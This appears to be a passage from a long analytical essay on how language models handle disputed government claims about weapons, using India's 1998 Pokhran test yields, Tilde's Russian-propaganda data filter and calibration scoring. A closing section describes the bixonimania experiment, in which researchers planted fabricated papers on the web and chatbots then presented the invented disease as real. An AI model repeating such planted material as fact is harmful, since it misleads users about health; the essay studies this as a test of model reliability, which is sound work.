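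Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check the statistics. They conclude that this produced only blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their results for Opus 4.5 are a little more encouraging, since a general instruction to check whether the numbers were consistent lowered its score by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. For other models the difference was small or reversed.

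Finally, they varied whether the thread mentioned a source's conflict of interest. This shifted the average score by 0.018, compared with 0.445 for adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare number. People do seem to react to such information. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge attempts to influence them, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because some mentions of a conflict were vague. In one, an analyst adds, "Same model I built when I sourced them", which a reader could take as a sign of experience. Nobody appears to have tested how models respond when a prompt plainly states that a government benefits if people believe its claim.

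### When the government is the interested party

Schuster and colleagues invented government agencies, including civil registries, which have good records and little reason to lie about a birth date. If a registry would list a given date with probability 0.95 when it was right and 0.01 when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 95. The ministry's announcement about its new weapon had a ratio of 1.5. The government with the best information about a weapon often also has the strongest reason to mislead. A model that has learned to trust governments from registries and statistics offices could give the registry's date and the ministry's announcement the same weight.

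Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they don't claim that models should always rank governments first. They point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that expertise depends on the subject. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper Pravda on atomic submarines. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have ranked Pravda above Oppenheimer.

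Distrusting every government would also be a mistake. A defence ministry has little reason to lie about how many axles a missile launcher has if anyone can count them in a photograph. An admission that a test failed is usually stronger evidence than a claim of success, because most governments would prefer to hide a failure. However, a government that wanted its enemy to relax might invent a failure. Parts of the same government can also have different interests. GAO, which works for Congress, exposed the Army's plan to fake hits in its missile defence tests.

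A model also can't simply rely on agreement between opponents. The Tarn's government wants people to believe the missile has a range of 2,000 kilometres because that deters the neighbour. The neighbour's air force may willingly repeat the figure because it helps win money for missile defences. Even without copying each other, both would give the higher number if the missile could fly only 1,400 kilometres.

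## What a model should say when a military fact is disputed

Weighing the sources can give a probability that a claim about a weapon is true, but developers still have to decide what a model should tell the user. They can keep suspect sources away from the model, have it report who claims what without taking sides, have it give a verdict with a probability, or have it defer to a reliable source and decline to answer if there is none. This section describes only one test of these policies, which was of a filter against Russian propaganda. It compares the policies using the example of a nuclear device that India tested in 1998. Nobody outside the Indian government has established whether the official figure for the device's explosive power was wrong, let alone deceptive.

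### How large was India's thermonuclear test?

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Six days later its Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) and Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) announced the yield of each device, which is the energy its explosion released, in kilotons of TNT. They reported about 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, about 12 for an ordinary fission device, and less than one for the third device. A thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to ignite a second stage, in which hydrogen nuclei fuse, so the explosion is much smaller if the second stage fails.

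All three devices went off together, so foreign seismologists recorded a single event and could estimate only the combined yield. Physics Today (1998) reported that scientists at US weapons laboratories put it at 15 to 25 kilotons, less than half the total India claimed. The American seismologist Terry Wallace estimated 10 to 15 kilotons, and a team led by Brian Barker estimated 9 to 16.

Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, disputed the two lowest estimates. They worked at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), the government laboratory that designed the device, and calculated a total of 58 kilotons, give or take 5. One of their methods was to compare the explosions with India's first nuclear test, which took place in the same desert in 1974. Waves from two explosions at one site pass through similar rock, so the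 difference between their seismic magnitudes gives the ratio of their yields:

difference in magnitude = C × log₁₀(yield in 1998 / yield in 1974)

C is between 0.75 and 0.8. Sikka and colleagues found a magnitude difference of about 0.5, which makes the 1998 explosions about 4.45 times as powerful as the one in 1974. If the 1974 test yielded 12 or 13 kilotons, the 1998 total was 53 to 58 kilotons. The 0.5 includes a correction, because they believed the two large explosions, a kilometre apart on an east-west line, had partly cancelled each other's seismic waves in most directions.

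In *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, Douglas et al. (2001) rejected that correction. They compared the 1974 and 1998 tests at 12 stations that had recorded both, and found a maximum of about 40 kilotons for 1998 if the 1974 test yielded 13. But one Indian estimate for 1974 is only 8 kilotons, which would lower the maximum to about 25. A separate estimate from surface waves was 15 to 20 kilotons. They concluded that the total was closer to 20 kilotons than to 60.

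BARC also published evidence about the thermonuclear device alone. Manohar, Tomar and colleagues (1999), in *Post Shot Radioactivity Measurements on Samples Extracted from Thermonuclear Test Site*, analysed rock from deep under the site for fission products and for isotopes created by the fast neutrons from fusion. They calculated a yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10. Radiochemistry is one of the better ways to measure a yield, but only BARC had the samples, and the calculation required an assumption about how many neutrons escaped from the device, whose design is secret.

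Santhanam (2009), who had been DRDO's project leader for the 1998 tests, disagreed. In *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, a newspaper article he wrote with a former government science adviser, he said that the thermonuclear device's second stage had not worked. DRDO ran the seismic instruments at the site, which measured 25 kilotons for the fission device. That device left a crater 25 metres across. Santhanam argued that a 50-kiloton thermonuclear explosion would have left a crater almost 70 metres across and wrecked the shaft, but there was no crater and the shaft survived. He gave no yield for the thermonuclear device. That December, Mainstream's *On Thermonuclear Weapon Capability and its Implications for Credible Minimum Deterrence* (2009) carried a statement by other senior Indian scientists who also said that the thermonuclear device had failed.

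In the official reply, reported by The Hindu, R. Chidambaram, who had headed India's atomic energy commission in 1998, now gave 45 kilotons for the thermonuclear device and 15 for the fission device. He said that DRDO's data contained anomalies, and that the missing crater was due to the two devices having been in different rock. He also said he could not understand which scaling law Santhanam had used. That complaint is reasonable, because by a common rule of thumb a crater's width grows with the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield would then widen a 25-metre crater to about 31 metres, not 70, although depth and rock matter too.

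The critics' figures also conflict with each other. Santhanam put the fission device alone at 25 kilotons, more than Barker's team estimated for all three devices combined. His testimony supports the view that the second stage failed, but it does not confirm the lowest seismic estimates.

He also said that BARC chemists who had analysed samples from the 1974 test told him the government had announced a substantially higher yield than they had reported. This is second-hand, but if it is true, BARC's scientists used one inflated official figure to support another in their seismic comparison. The dispute continues because people still base policy views on it. South Asian Voices (2025) describes Indian commentators who want India to test again if the United States does, partly to end doubts about the 1998 tests.

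### Keeping suspect sources out

If developers remove a state's false claims before training, they do not have to rely on the model to detect them later. The Latvian company Tilde took this approach with its open model for European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the company blocked listed websites and applied a further filter only to Russian text. Software sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics based on which words tend to occur together. The developers then deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. As far as they know, nobody had filtered training data for propaganda this way before.

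The developers' best argument concerns Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, so Russian web pages about the war mostly give the state's view. A model cannot correct that view by comparing more pages of the same kind. The same problem arises when a state denies a weapon's true performance. The developers also cite NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, but it is weaker support because it could not separate the effects of training from those of web search.

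The filter deletes true reports along with false ones. Meduza, a Russian news outlet based in Latvia because of censorship at home, covers the war in Russian, so the filter probably deletes many of its articles. It would also delete a Russian military blogger's complaint that a missile keeps missing, which may be better evidence than anything the defence ministry publishes. Tilde's developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filter helped, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

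Someone also has to choose what to exclude. Tilde's developers say they were legally required to block sanctioned sites, but no law required them to delete whole topics. They justify treating Russian differently by saying text in their other languages comes from places where people can publish competing views. But one of those languages is Turkish, and Turkey has jailed many journalists for their work.

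Supporters of filtering can reasonably defend a propaganda filter on the grounds that every training set already reflects somebody's exclusions, that Tilde at least published its criteria, that 5 percent of the text in one language is a small loss, and that a model with web search can look up what it missed. This defence is weaker for weapons, because the interested government may be the only source of essential facts. Seismic records do not show what kind of device exploded. A model that had never read India's official statements would not know that one of the devices was supposed to be a hydrogen bomb, and could not explain what the critics deny.

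### Reporting who claims what

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not state seriously contested assertions as facts. They should attribute each one to the people who make it, and describe the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence there. For example, a copy of the Wikipedia article *India and weapons of mass destruction* lists India's largest test as 45 kilotons, with the label "Government of India claims", and lists the date of the first fusion test as "Unclear".

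An answer that attributes the figure to India's government stays true even if archival records later disprove the figure, because the government did announce it. It also restores the source that writers dropped when they copied the figure. And it leaves the judgment to the reader, who may know more about seismology than the model does.

The usual objection to reporting both figures is that it creates false balance. Two figures side by side look equally well supported, and a reader who knows nothing else may settle on a number in between. A government that cannot convince others of its missile's claimed range may be satisfied with this uncertainty, because a neighbour that thinks the missile might reach its capital has to plan for it.

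Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives views space in proportion to their prominence in published sources, not equal space. But prominence is a poor measure of support for a claim about a weapon. The Tarn's official range appears on 300 pages and a foreign institute's estimate might appear on five, so an article that followed the published record would give nearly all its space to the ministry's figure. A better rule would be to count independent measurements instead of publications, and to say what each source could know and what it stands to gain. For India's test, a model could give the reader most of what a verdict would by pointing out that the high figures all come from the government's own scientists, while several groups abroad reached lower ones.

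### Giving a verdict with a probability

American intelligence analysts have to give a judgment, and Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, defines the terms they use for likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts must also state the basis for a judgment, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. When they describe a source, they may need to mention factors such as its access, its motives and possible denial and deception. The agencies adopted the directive in 2007, after their confident judgments about Iraq's weapons proved wrong.

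The case for stating odds as numbers is that people interpret words very differently. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A reader making a decision needs to know which odds the writer meant.

A useful answer about India's test would give a probability for a definite claim, such as that the thermonuclear device yielded less than 30 kilotons. About 75 percent seems defensible. Douglas's comparison allows a total of at most about 40 kilotons, and subtracting the official 12 for the fission device leaves at most about 28 for the thermonuclear one. Most other foreign estimates are lower. The opposing evidence comes from BARC, which designed the device and had a reputation to protect, although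 its scientists also had data that nobody else did.

No calculation produced that 75, however. A model can attach a percentage to any claim, and a user may mistake it for a measurement. The figure may also be more precise than the evidence justifies. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, notes that formulas for converting seismic signals into yields differ by more than a factor of four, and that Wallace's was at the low end. Foreign experts have also shared the same error. Sikka and colleagues recall that some American seismologists put Soviet tests at 300 to 500 kilotons because they used a formula from Nevada, and that joint experiments later supported a figure near 150.

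The best reply shows how much the number depends on its assumptions. A model could say "between 60 and 85 percent" and add that a reliable estimate of the 1974 test's yield would narrow the range. Where reasonable assumptions lead to very different answers, the model should say so instead of choosing one. In the earlier example of a new weapon, changing only the assumed rate of bluffing moved the probability between 27 and 69 percent. A single figure of 48 percent would hide that the answer depends almost entirely on the government's honesty.

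### Deferring to a reliable source, or declining

Some people would prefer that a model not judge disputed military facts at all. Models treat copies of a claim as new evidence, and impossible statistics can sway their answers, so their verdicts may be worse than those of institutions that employ specialists and have to answer for mistakes. A model used by hundreds of millions of people also repeats the same mistake to all of them. On this view, the model should report what the most reliable source says. If no source is reliable, it should say that it doesn't know.

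The authority on a weapon often has a stake in the answer. India's atomic energy department is the authority on India's tests by the usual criteria of official standing and expertise, so a model that defers to it will answer "43 kilotons". Declining to answer avoids that error but leaves the user to search the web, and in NPR's tests search engines challenged false stories less often than chatbots did.

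A model could instead defer to the best-informed source without a stake in the answer. For nuclear tests, that might be the monitoring network for the treaty that bans them. Its data centre put the explosions of 11 May at magnitude 5.0. But experts disagree about how to convert that magnitude into a yield in kilotons.

The rules that AI companies write for their models draw on several of these policies. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, whose February 2025 version told models to "assume an objective point of view", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under that rule, a model should describe the significant views fairly and pay particular attention to those that reliable sources support. This works well for India's test only if judging a source's reliability includes considering its interests, rather than just whether it is official. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)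 report that an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A user who asks how India's bomb reached 43 kilotons is relying on such a premise, unless a government's announcement about its own weapon counts as support.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* to describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and they say it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". They want Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to treat contested questions even-handedly without suggesting that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. Claude should therefore say when the evidence against an official figure is strong, but it can leave the question open when the evidence is ambiguous.

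Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering all of the company's Model Spec except its rules on images and agents. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the answers, scored highest at 89 percent. The prompts covered simple everyday situations, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would treat a ministry's claim about a missile.

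### The four policies side by side

Suppose a user asks how large India's thermonuclear test was. The answers might read as follows, with two versions for the last policy:

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the interested party out | Most foreign estimates put India's explosions of 11 May 1998 at 9 to 25 kilotons in total. |
| Report who claims what | India's government says 43 to 45 kilotons, and its scientists calculated about 50 from rock samples. Most foreign estimates for all the explosions that day total 9 to 25. K. Santhanam, who led the test project, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear stage had failed. |
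| Give a verdict | Probably less than 30 kilotons (about 75 percent), and so well short of the 43 that India announced. Seismic records point to a smaller explosion, and the evidence for the official figure comes from the laboratory that designed the device. The main uncertainties are the local rock and the size of India's 1974 test. |
| Defer to the authority | About 43 kilotons, according to India's Department of Atomic Energy. |
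| Decline | Public evidence does not settle the yield, so there is no reliable figure to give. |

The first answer doesn't address the question, because it gives a total for several devices without saying which of them was thermonuclear. The deferring answer names its source, but most readers would still believe a figure that is probably too high. Declining to answer is honest about the yield but leaves out what people do know.

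Giving a verdict serves the user best here, provided the model also names the sources when the user wants them. A verdict tells the user which way the evidence points and what could change the conclusion, but this works only if independent evidence exists. Until a foreign ship tracks the Tarn, a model has only the ministry's announcement, and the most useful answer would be that all the public figures come from one source with a stake in them. Adding a percentage would help little.

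### Whether to name a suspected deception

A model can say that a figure is probably wrong without saying that anybody lied. The headline of Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) went further than the findings it reported. Barker's team had concluded that the explosions were smaller and fewer than the two governments claimed. Seismic waves can show that an announced yield is too high, but not whether the officials knew that.

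Santhanam's article comes closer to evidence of intent. He wrote that DRDO reported lower yields to the government in 1998, and that the national security adviser held a meeting about the report, took a "voice vote" and backed BARC. If this account is right, the government hid a disagreement among its own scientists, which is a form of denial. BARC's scientists may still have believed their figure.

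The accusers have interests too. Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998) names Santhanam among the officials who presented the thermonuclear test to the public. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) reports that in 2009 he said the test had failed and argued that India should therefore not rush to sign the test ban treaty. Some seismologists wanted to show that the treaty's monitoring network could measure small tests, because doubts about this were holding up the treaty's approval in the US Congress. Douglas's estimate is less open to this suspicion because he and his co-authors thought the network would deter secret tests in the region even if India's figure was correct.

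If a model mentions deception only after somebody has proved it, it will help the governments that deceive best, because a good deception leaves little proof. But accusers can be wrong, as the first reports about the rigged American missile defence tests were. A model that accused governments freely would make many such errors, and some of its accusations would end up on web pages that later models train on.

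A model should report the grounds for suspicion without drawing a conclusion about intent. If a user asks whether India lied, the model could say that the announced yield is probably too high, that the government had a reason to exaggerate, and that the project leader says officials overruled a lower estimate. It should add that no public evidence shows officials knew the figure was false. If the user asks only for the yield, one clause about the government's motive is enough.

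### The same standard for every government

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to be consistent by "applying the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". The rule is about fairness between people. In its example, a model has to give the same proof the same grade whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. A tester could make the same kind of comparison between governments by describing an invented missile, its announced range and the available evidence, and changing only the name of the country. If the model calls the figure "a claim" for Iran and "the range" for France, there should be a reason for the difference.

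A government's past deceptions and its treatment of journalists affect how likely it is to make a false claim and how likely anyone is to expose it. Treating governments equally therefore means asking the same questions about each, even though the answers will differ. Tilde's argument about Russian law meets this standard because it rests on a condition that anyone can check in another country. Its decision to filter only Russian does not fully meet the standard, because the developers did not apply the same condition to Turkish.

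A model that reports doubts about India's claimed yields should also report doubts about Pakistan's. The same seismologists questioned both, and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*, outside experts endorsed their findings. American statements need the same care. In 2025 President Trump said that Pakistan and other countries were secretly testing nuclear weapons, in explosions too small for the monitoring network to detect. If the network could not have detected such tests, the lack of detections is weak evidence against the claim. The claim could still be false, so a model should attribute it to Trump, just as it attributes the 43-kiloton figure to India.

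## Scoring calibration when the truth comes late or stays secret

A model might put the chance that India's thermonuclear test was weak at 75 percent. To check its calibration, a tester needs many such estimates and the true answer to each. When the weapon is secret, testers can wait for an archive to open, invent claims whose truth they already know, or leave the scoring to people with access to the secrets. Research bearing on these options used general knowledge questions, a made-up disease and forecasts of world events, but none of it scored a language model on state deception about weapons.

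### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (*f* − *c*)²

Testers average the score over many claims, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate.

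Suppose a model's real estimate is 0.7 that the Tarn cannot reach the neighbour's capital. It could report that number, hedge or exaggerate:

| Reported probability | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

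The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)², so any departure from 0.7 makes it worse. A rule that used the absolute difference between *f* and *c* would reward exaggeration, because an honest report of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30.

The pretraining loss has the same formula as the logarithmic score, so developers already train models with a proper scoring rule. But it rewards models for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

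A false claim stated with probability 0.999 receives a penalty of almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score. If the answer key might contain errors, as one based on intelligence files might, the Brier score is safer because one wrong entry cannot dominate the average.

### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, a tester groups claims by the probability the model gave them and plots the share of each group that proved true against that probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 32 of 50 claims given a probability of 0.8 are true, the point is at 0.64, below the diagonal, and the model is overconfident at that level.

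The calibration curve needs a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 claims a probability of 0.8, the share that prove true could range from about 64 to 96 percent by chance. With 400 claims, the range narrows to about 76 to 84 percent. The result also depends on how wide the probability groups are. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* graded a crowd's forecasts and measured a departure from the diagonal of 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide, but 0.0015 for the same forecasts with groups five points wide.

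Good calibration doesn't make a model informative. If 60 percent of official claims about weapons are true, a model that answers 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which claims to doubt. *How to measure metacognition* splits the average Brier score into parts that show the difference:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Resolution measures how well the model separates claims that are likely to be true from claims that are not. In this example the outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the model that always assigns 0.6 scores 0.24. A second model assigns 0.9 to half the claims and 0.3 to the other half, and the claims in each half turn out true at those rates. Its calibration error is also zero, but its resolution is 0.09, so it scores 0.24 − 0.09, or 0.15.

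### How often models guess

A model can also decline to answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined to answer.

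In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent in November, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second of all models for the share of questions it got right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put GPT-6 Astra at 51 percent and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92 percent. The firm removed easy questions from the test in October, so the rise from 51 to 59 percent doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

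The rate does not measure how often the model was right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. Together with the rate of 11 percent, this implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and gave partial answers or declined on the rest.

The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. A model that thinks its answer has probability *p* of being right expects 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above one half. A test that doesn't penalise wrong answers rewards guessing at any level of confidence. But the net score treats a model that is 51 percent sure the same as one that is 99 percent sure, so it can't replace a calibration curve.

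These figures probably understate the difficulty with weapons. Every question in the test has a known answer, and when a model hasn't learned it, there may be some sign of that, such as several weak candidates. For the Tarn's range, a model would have learned one strong candidate from 300 pages, so there would be no such sign to make it decline.

### Waiting for the archive

A tester who waits for declassification can score a model on real government deceptions, but once the truth is public, new models learn it. A current model asked whether the US Army faked the successful missile defence test of 1984 can draw on the General Accounting Office's report of 1994. The question therefore tests the model's memory rather than how it would have judged the evidence in 1990. Telling the model to pretend that the year is 1990 doesn't help much, because it has still been trained on the later text.

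The test needs a model trained only on text from before the disclosure, and some such models exist. In 2025, He, Lv, Manela and Wu described a series of small models, one for each year from 1999 on, each trained only on text up to that year. They built them for finance research, where training text that included next year's share prices would ruin a test. The same year, historians and economists in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models whose training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946.

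Neither set fits the missile defence case, which needs a model whose text ends between June 1984 and August 1993. The 1939 version of Ranke-4B would fit an older deception. Germany told other governments that its battleship *Bismarck*, launched that February, displaced 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, when it actually displaced about 41,700. A tester could ask the model how probable it is that the ship displaced more than 38,000 tons, and ask the same about other ships of the period whose official figures were accurate.

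Ordinary models also become date-limited as they age. Anyone can still download Llama 3.1 405B, whose training text ends 18 months before The Wall Street Journal reported on the Air Force colonel's doctored saucer photographs. A tester could ask it, with search switched off, how likely such an operation was. Old weights are cheap to store, and testers can use them again with a new question after each disclosure.

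A cutoff date for training data is hard to enforce. A web page first published in 1998 may contain a paragraph from 2015, and a scanned book may have a modern introduction. Developers may also tune an old base model on recent conversations, which can teach it later facts. The details in a question can also reveal the answer, since few people would ask about a colonel, a bar and doctored photographs unless something had happened there. A fair test would mix in equally specific false stories, or take every official claim from a fixed set of old newspapers before anyone checks which ones archival records have confirmed or refuted.

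Date-limited models are also small and weak compared with current ones. A model with four billion parameters might score poorly because it cannot reason about ships, and its score would be weak evidence of how a 2026 model treats a ministry's announcement.

### Released secrets are not a random sample

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 official claims about weapons, and 70 of them are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these claims. Journalists and investigators look for lies and eventually expose half of the 30 false claims, while the government confirms only a tenth of the 70 true ones because the weapons are still in service. The tester can then score only 15 false claims and 7 true ones. Because only 32 percent of this sample is true, the model looks badly overconfident.

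The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If half of the true claims are confirmed when the weapons are retired, but only a tenth of the deceptions are exposed because the rest still work or would embarrass somebody, the sample contains 35 true claims and three false ones. The same model looks much too cautious, since 92 percent of the claims in the sample that it rated at 0.7 were true.

A tester who knew the release rates could correct for them. In the first case, dividing 7 by 0.1 and 15 by 0.5 recovers 70 and 30. But nobody outside the government knows how many deceptions remain hidden, so the tester should repeat the calculation with different release rates and report how much the result changes.

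Declassification rules also shape the sample, because the facts most relevant to weapons deception are among the last to become public. Under a 2009 US executive order, most classified records become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can withhold records that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or reveal the technology of a current weapon system. The order does not cover data on nuclear weapon design.

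Testers could avoid the problem of later text by putting several hundred questions about secret weapons to today's models, storing the probabilities, and scoring them as governments release the answers. This would cost little and need no special model, but most of the scores would arrive long after people had stopped using the models.

### What scoring human analysts has shown

Weighing secret claims is more like intelligence forecasting than like answering general knowledge questions, and researchers have already scored intelligence analysts' forecasts. In the largest early study, from 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and checked them against what happened. The analysts were very well calibrated and separated likely events from unlikely ones well. Most of their remaining error was underconfidence,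 so events they called likely happened even more often than their probabilities implied. Moving the probabilities further from 0.5 by a fixed formula removed much of that error.

Most of those forecasts concerned political and security events whose outcomes later became public. No ministry can hide the fall of a government for decades, for example. The study shows that professionals can be well calibrated on hard subjects, but it can't show that they are equally good at judging figures that another state has falsified. The American analysts who overestimated Soviet bombers and Iraqi weapons faced that second task.

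Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest a possible reason why the Canadian analysts were underconfident. They argue that the views of respected insiders have set the standards of intelligence work without proper testing, and that training against one bias can push people into its opposite. Analysts repeatedly warned about overconfidence may learn to hedge. Training a model to sound modest could produce the same fault, which a calibration curve would reveal.

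Older reports usually state likelihood in words, and turning words into numbers adds error. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market open to cleared staff. Five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied, and the market was more accurate than those estimates. When Mandel reanalysed the data, he found that the analysts' estimates closely followed their own opinions on the same questions, so part of the score reflected the readers rather than the reports. A tester who converts a chatbot's "probably" into a number faces the same risk, so it is better to ask the chatbot for a number.

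### The disease that did not exist

A tester who makes up a claim knows at once that it is false and doesn't have to wait for an archive to open. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turned the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. The experiment concerned medicine and involved no state, but like a successful military deception, it began with a data void, a topic on which little or no information is available.

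She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show students how information travels from the web into a language model. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. She expected a filter somewhere to stop the papers.

The bixonimania papers contained plenty of warnings. The name was wrong for an eye condition, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, worked at a university that doesn't exist, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania (2024)*, reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for money and "its work in advanced trickery". Some clues required a little knowledge to spot.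 The paper divides its subjects into skin types Q to Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI, and its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. It also cites articles on bixonimania from 2023, before the team had invented the word.

Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the invented disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes Nature's findings. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the users' questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, then bixonimania after she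 had ruled out the common causes and mentioned screens.

The dates suggest that the first answers came from web search, although Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl and training. The blog posts dated from March, the first paper appeared in late April and the second on 6 May, so the chatbots that described the disease in April had almost certainly not trained on any of this text. Later models may also have learned it in training, but nobody has published a comparison with search switched off.

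### How it entered a medical journal

In November 2024, three dermatologists in India published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 real patients with dark skin around the eyes, in the journal Cureus. In their discussion of screen time, they wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited one of the fake papers. Cureus reviews papers before publication, but the reviewers let the sentence through. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident, which is plausible but untested.

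Cureus retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. The journal cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The preprint server withdrew the paper credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April, three days after Nature's article. It had been online for 23 months with the words "made-up individuals" in its methods section.

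Later accounts of the hoax contained errors of their own. *Bixonimania*, an article from aicentral, traces a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. The 40 million figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. The same article says the retraction came nearly two years after the journal published the study, but the gap was 16 months.

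### Was it ethical, and was it a calibration test?

Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted doctors and patients to keep the experiment from doing harm. The supposed disease was mild, and anyone who read the papers could see the joke. But the second paper states that an ethics board approved the trial and that participants consented, in sentences that look exactly like those in honest papers. People with sore eyes received false information without agreeing to take part. Someone who accepted the diagnosis might have left an infection or an allergy untreated, although there is no report of this. The false sentence in a medical journal was a harm that the team did not intend and could not undo for 16 months.

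The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat an absurd claim, but it doesn't measure calibration, because it has one false claim and no true ones, and the published answers contain no probabilities. A model that expressed doubt about every claim would have passed. The answers are also poor evidence of belief, because they can change within days. In the spring of 2026, according to Tangermann, ChatGPT's answer to Nature was that the disease was probably made up, but a few days later its answer was that the disease was real. The test works only once, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that chatbots can find.

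A better version would keep the invented material off the public web, as Slocum and colleagues did when they trained a model on synthetic documents about false facts. A tester could write a closed collection of documents about 200 invented missiles, some with honest official ranges and some with false ones, and let the model search only that collection. Testing the model on real but obscure missiles would show whether it also doubts true claims.

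Invented missiles also let the tester calculate the correct probability for every claim with Bayes' rule, because the tester decides how often each ministry bluffs and how reliable each radar is. In the earlier example of a new weapon whose government announces success, the correct probability was 0.27, so a model that assigns 0.7 has misjudged the evidence even if the weapon turns out to work. With real secrets, a tester learns only whether each claim was true and needs hundreds of claims to detect the same error.

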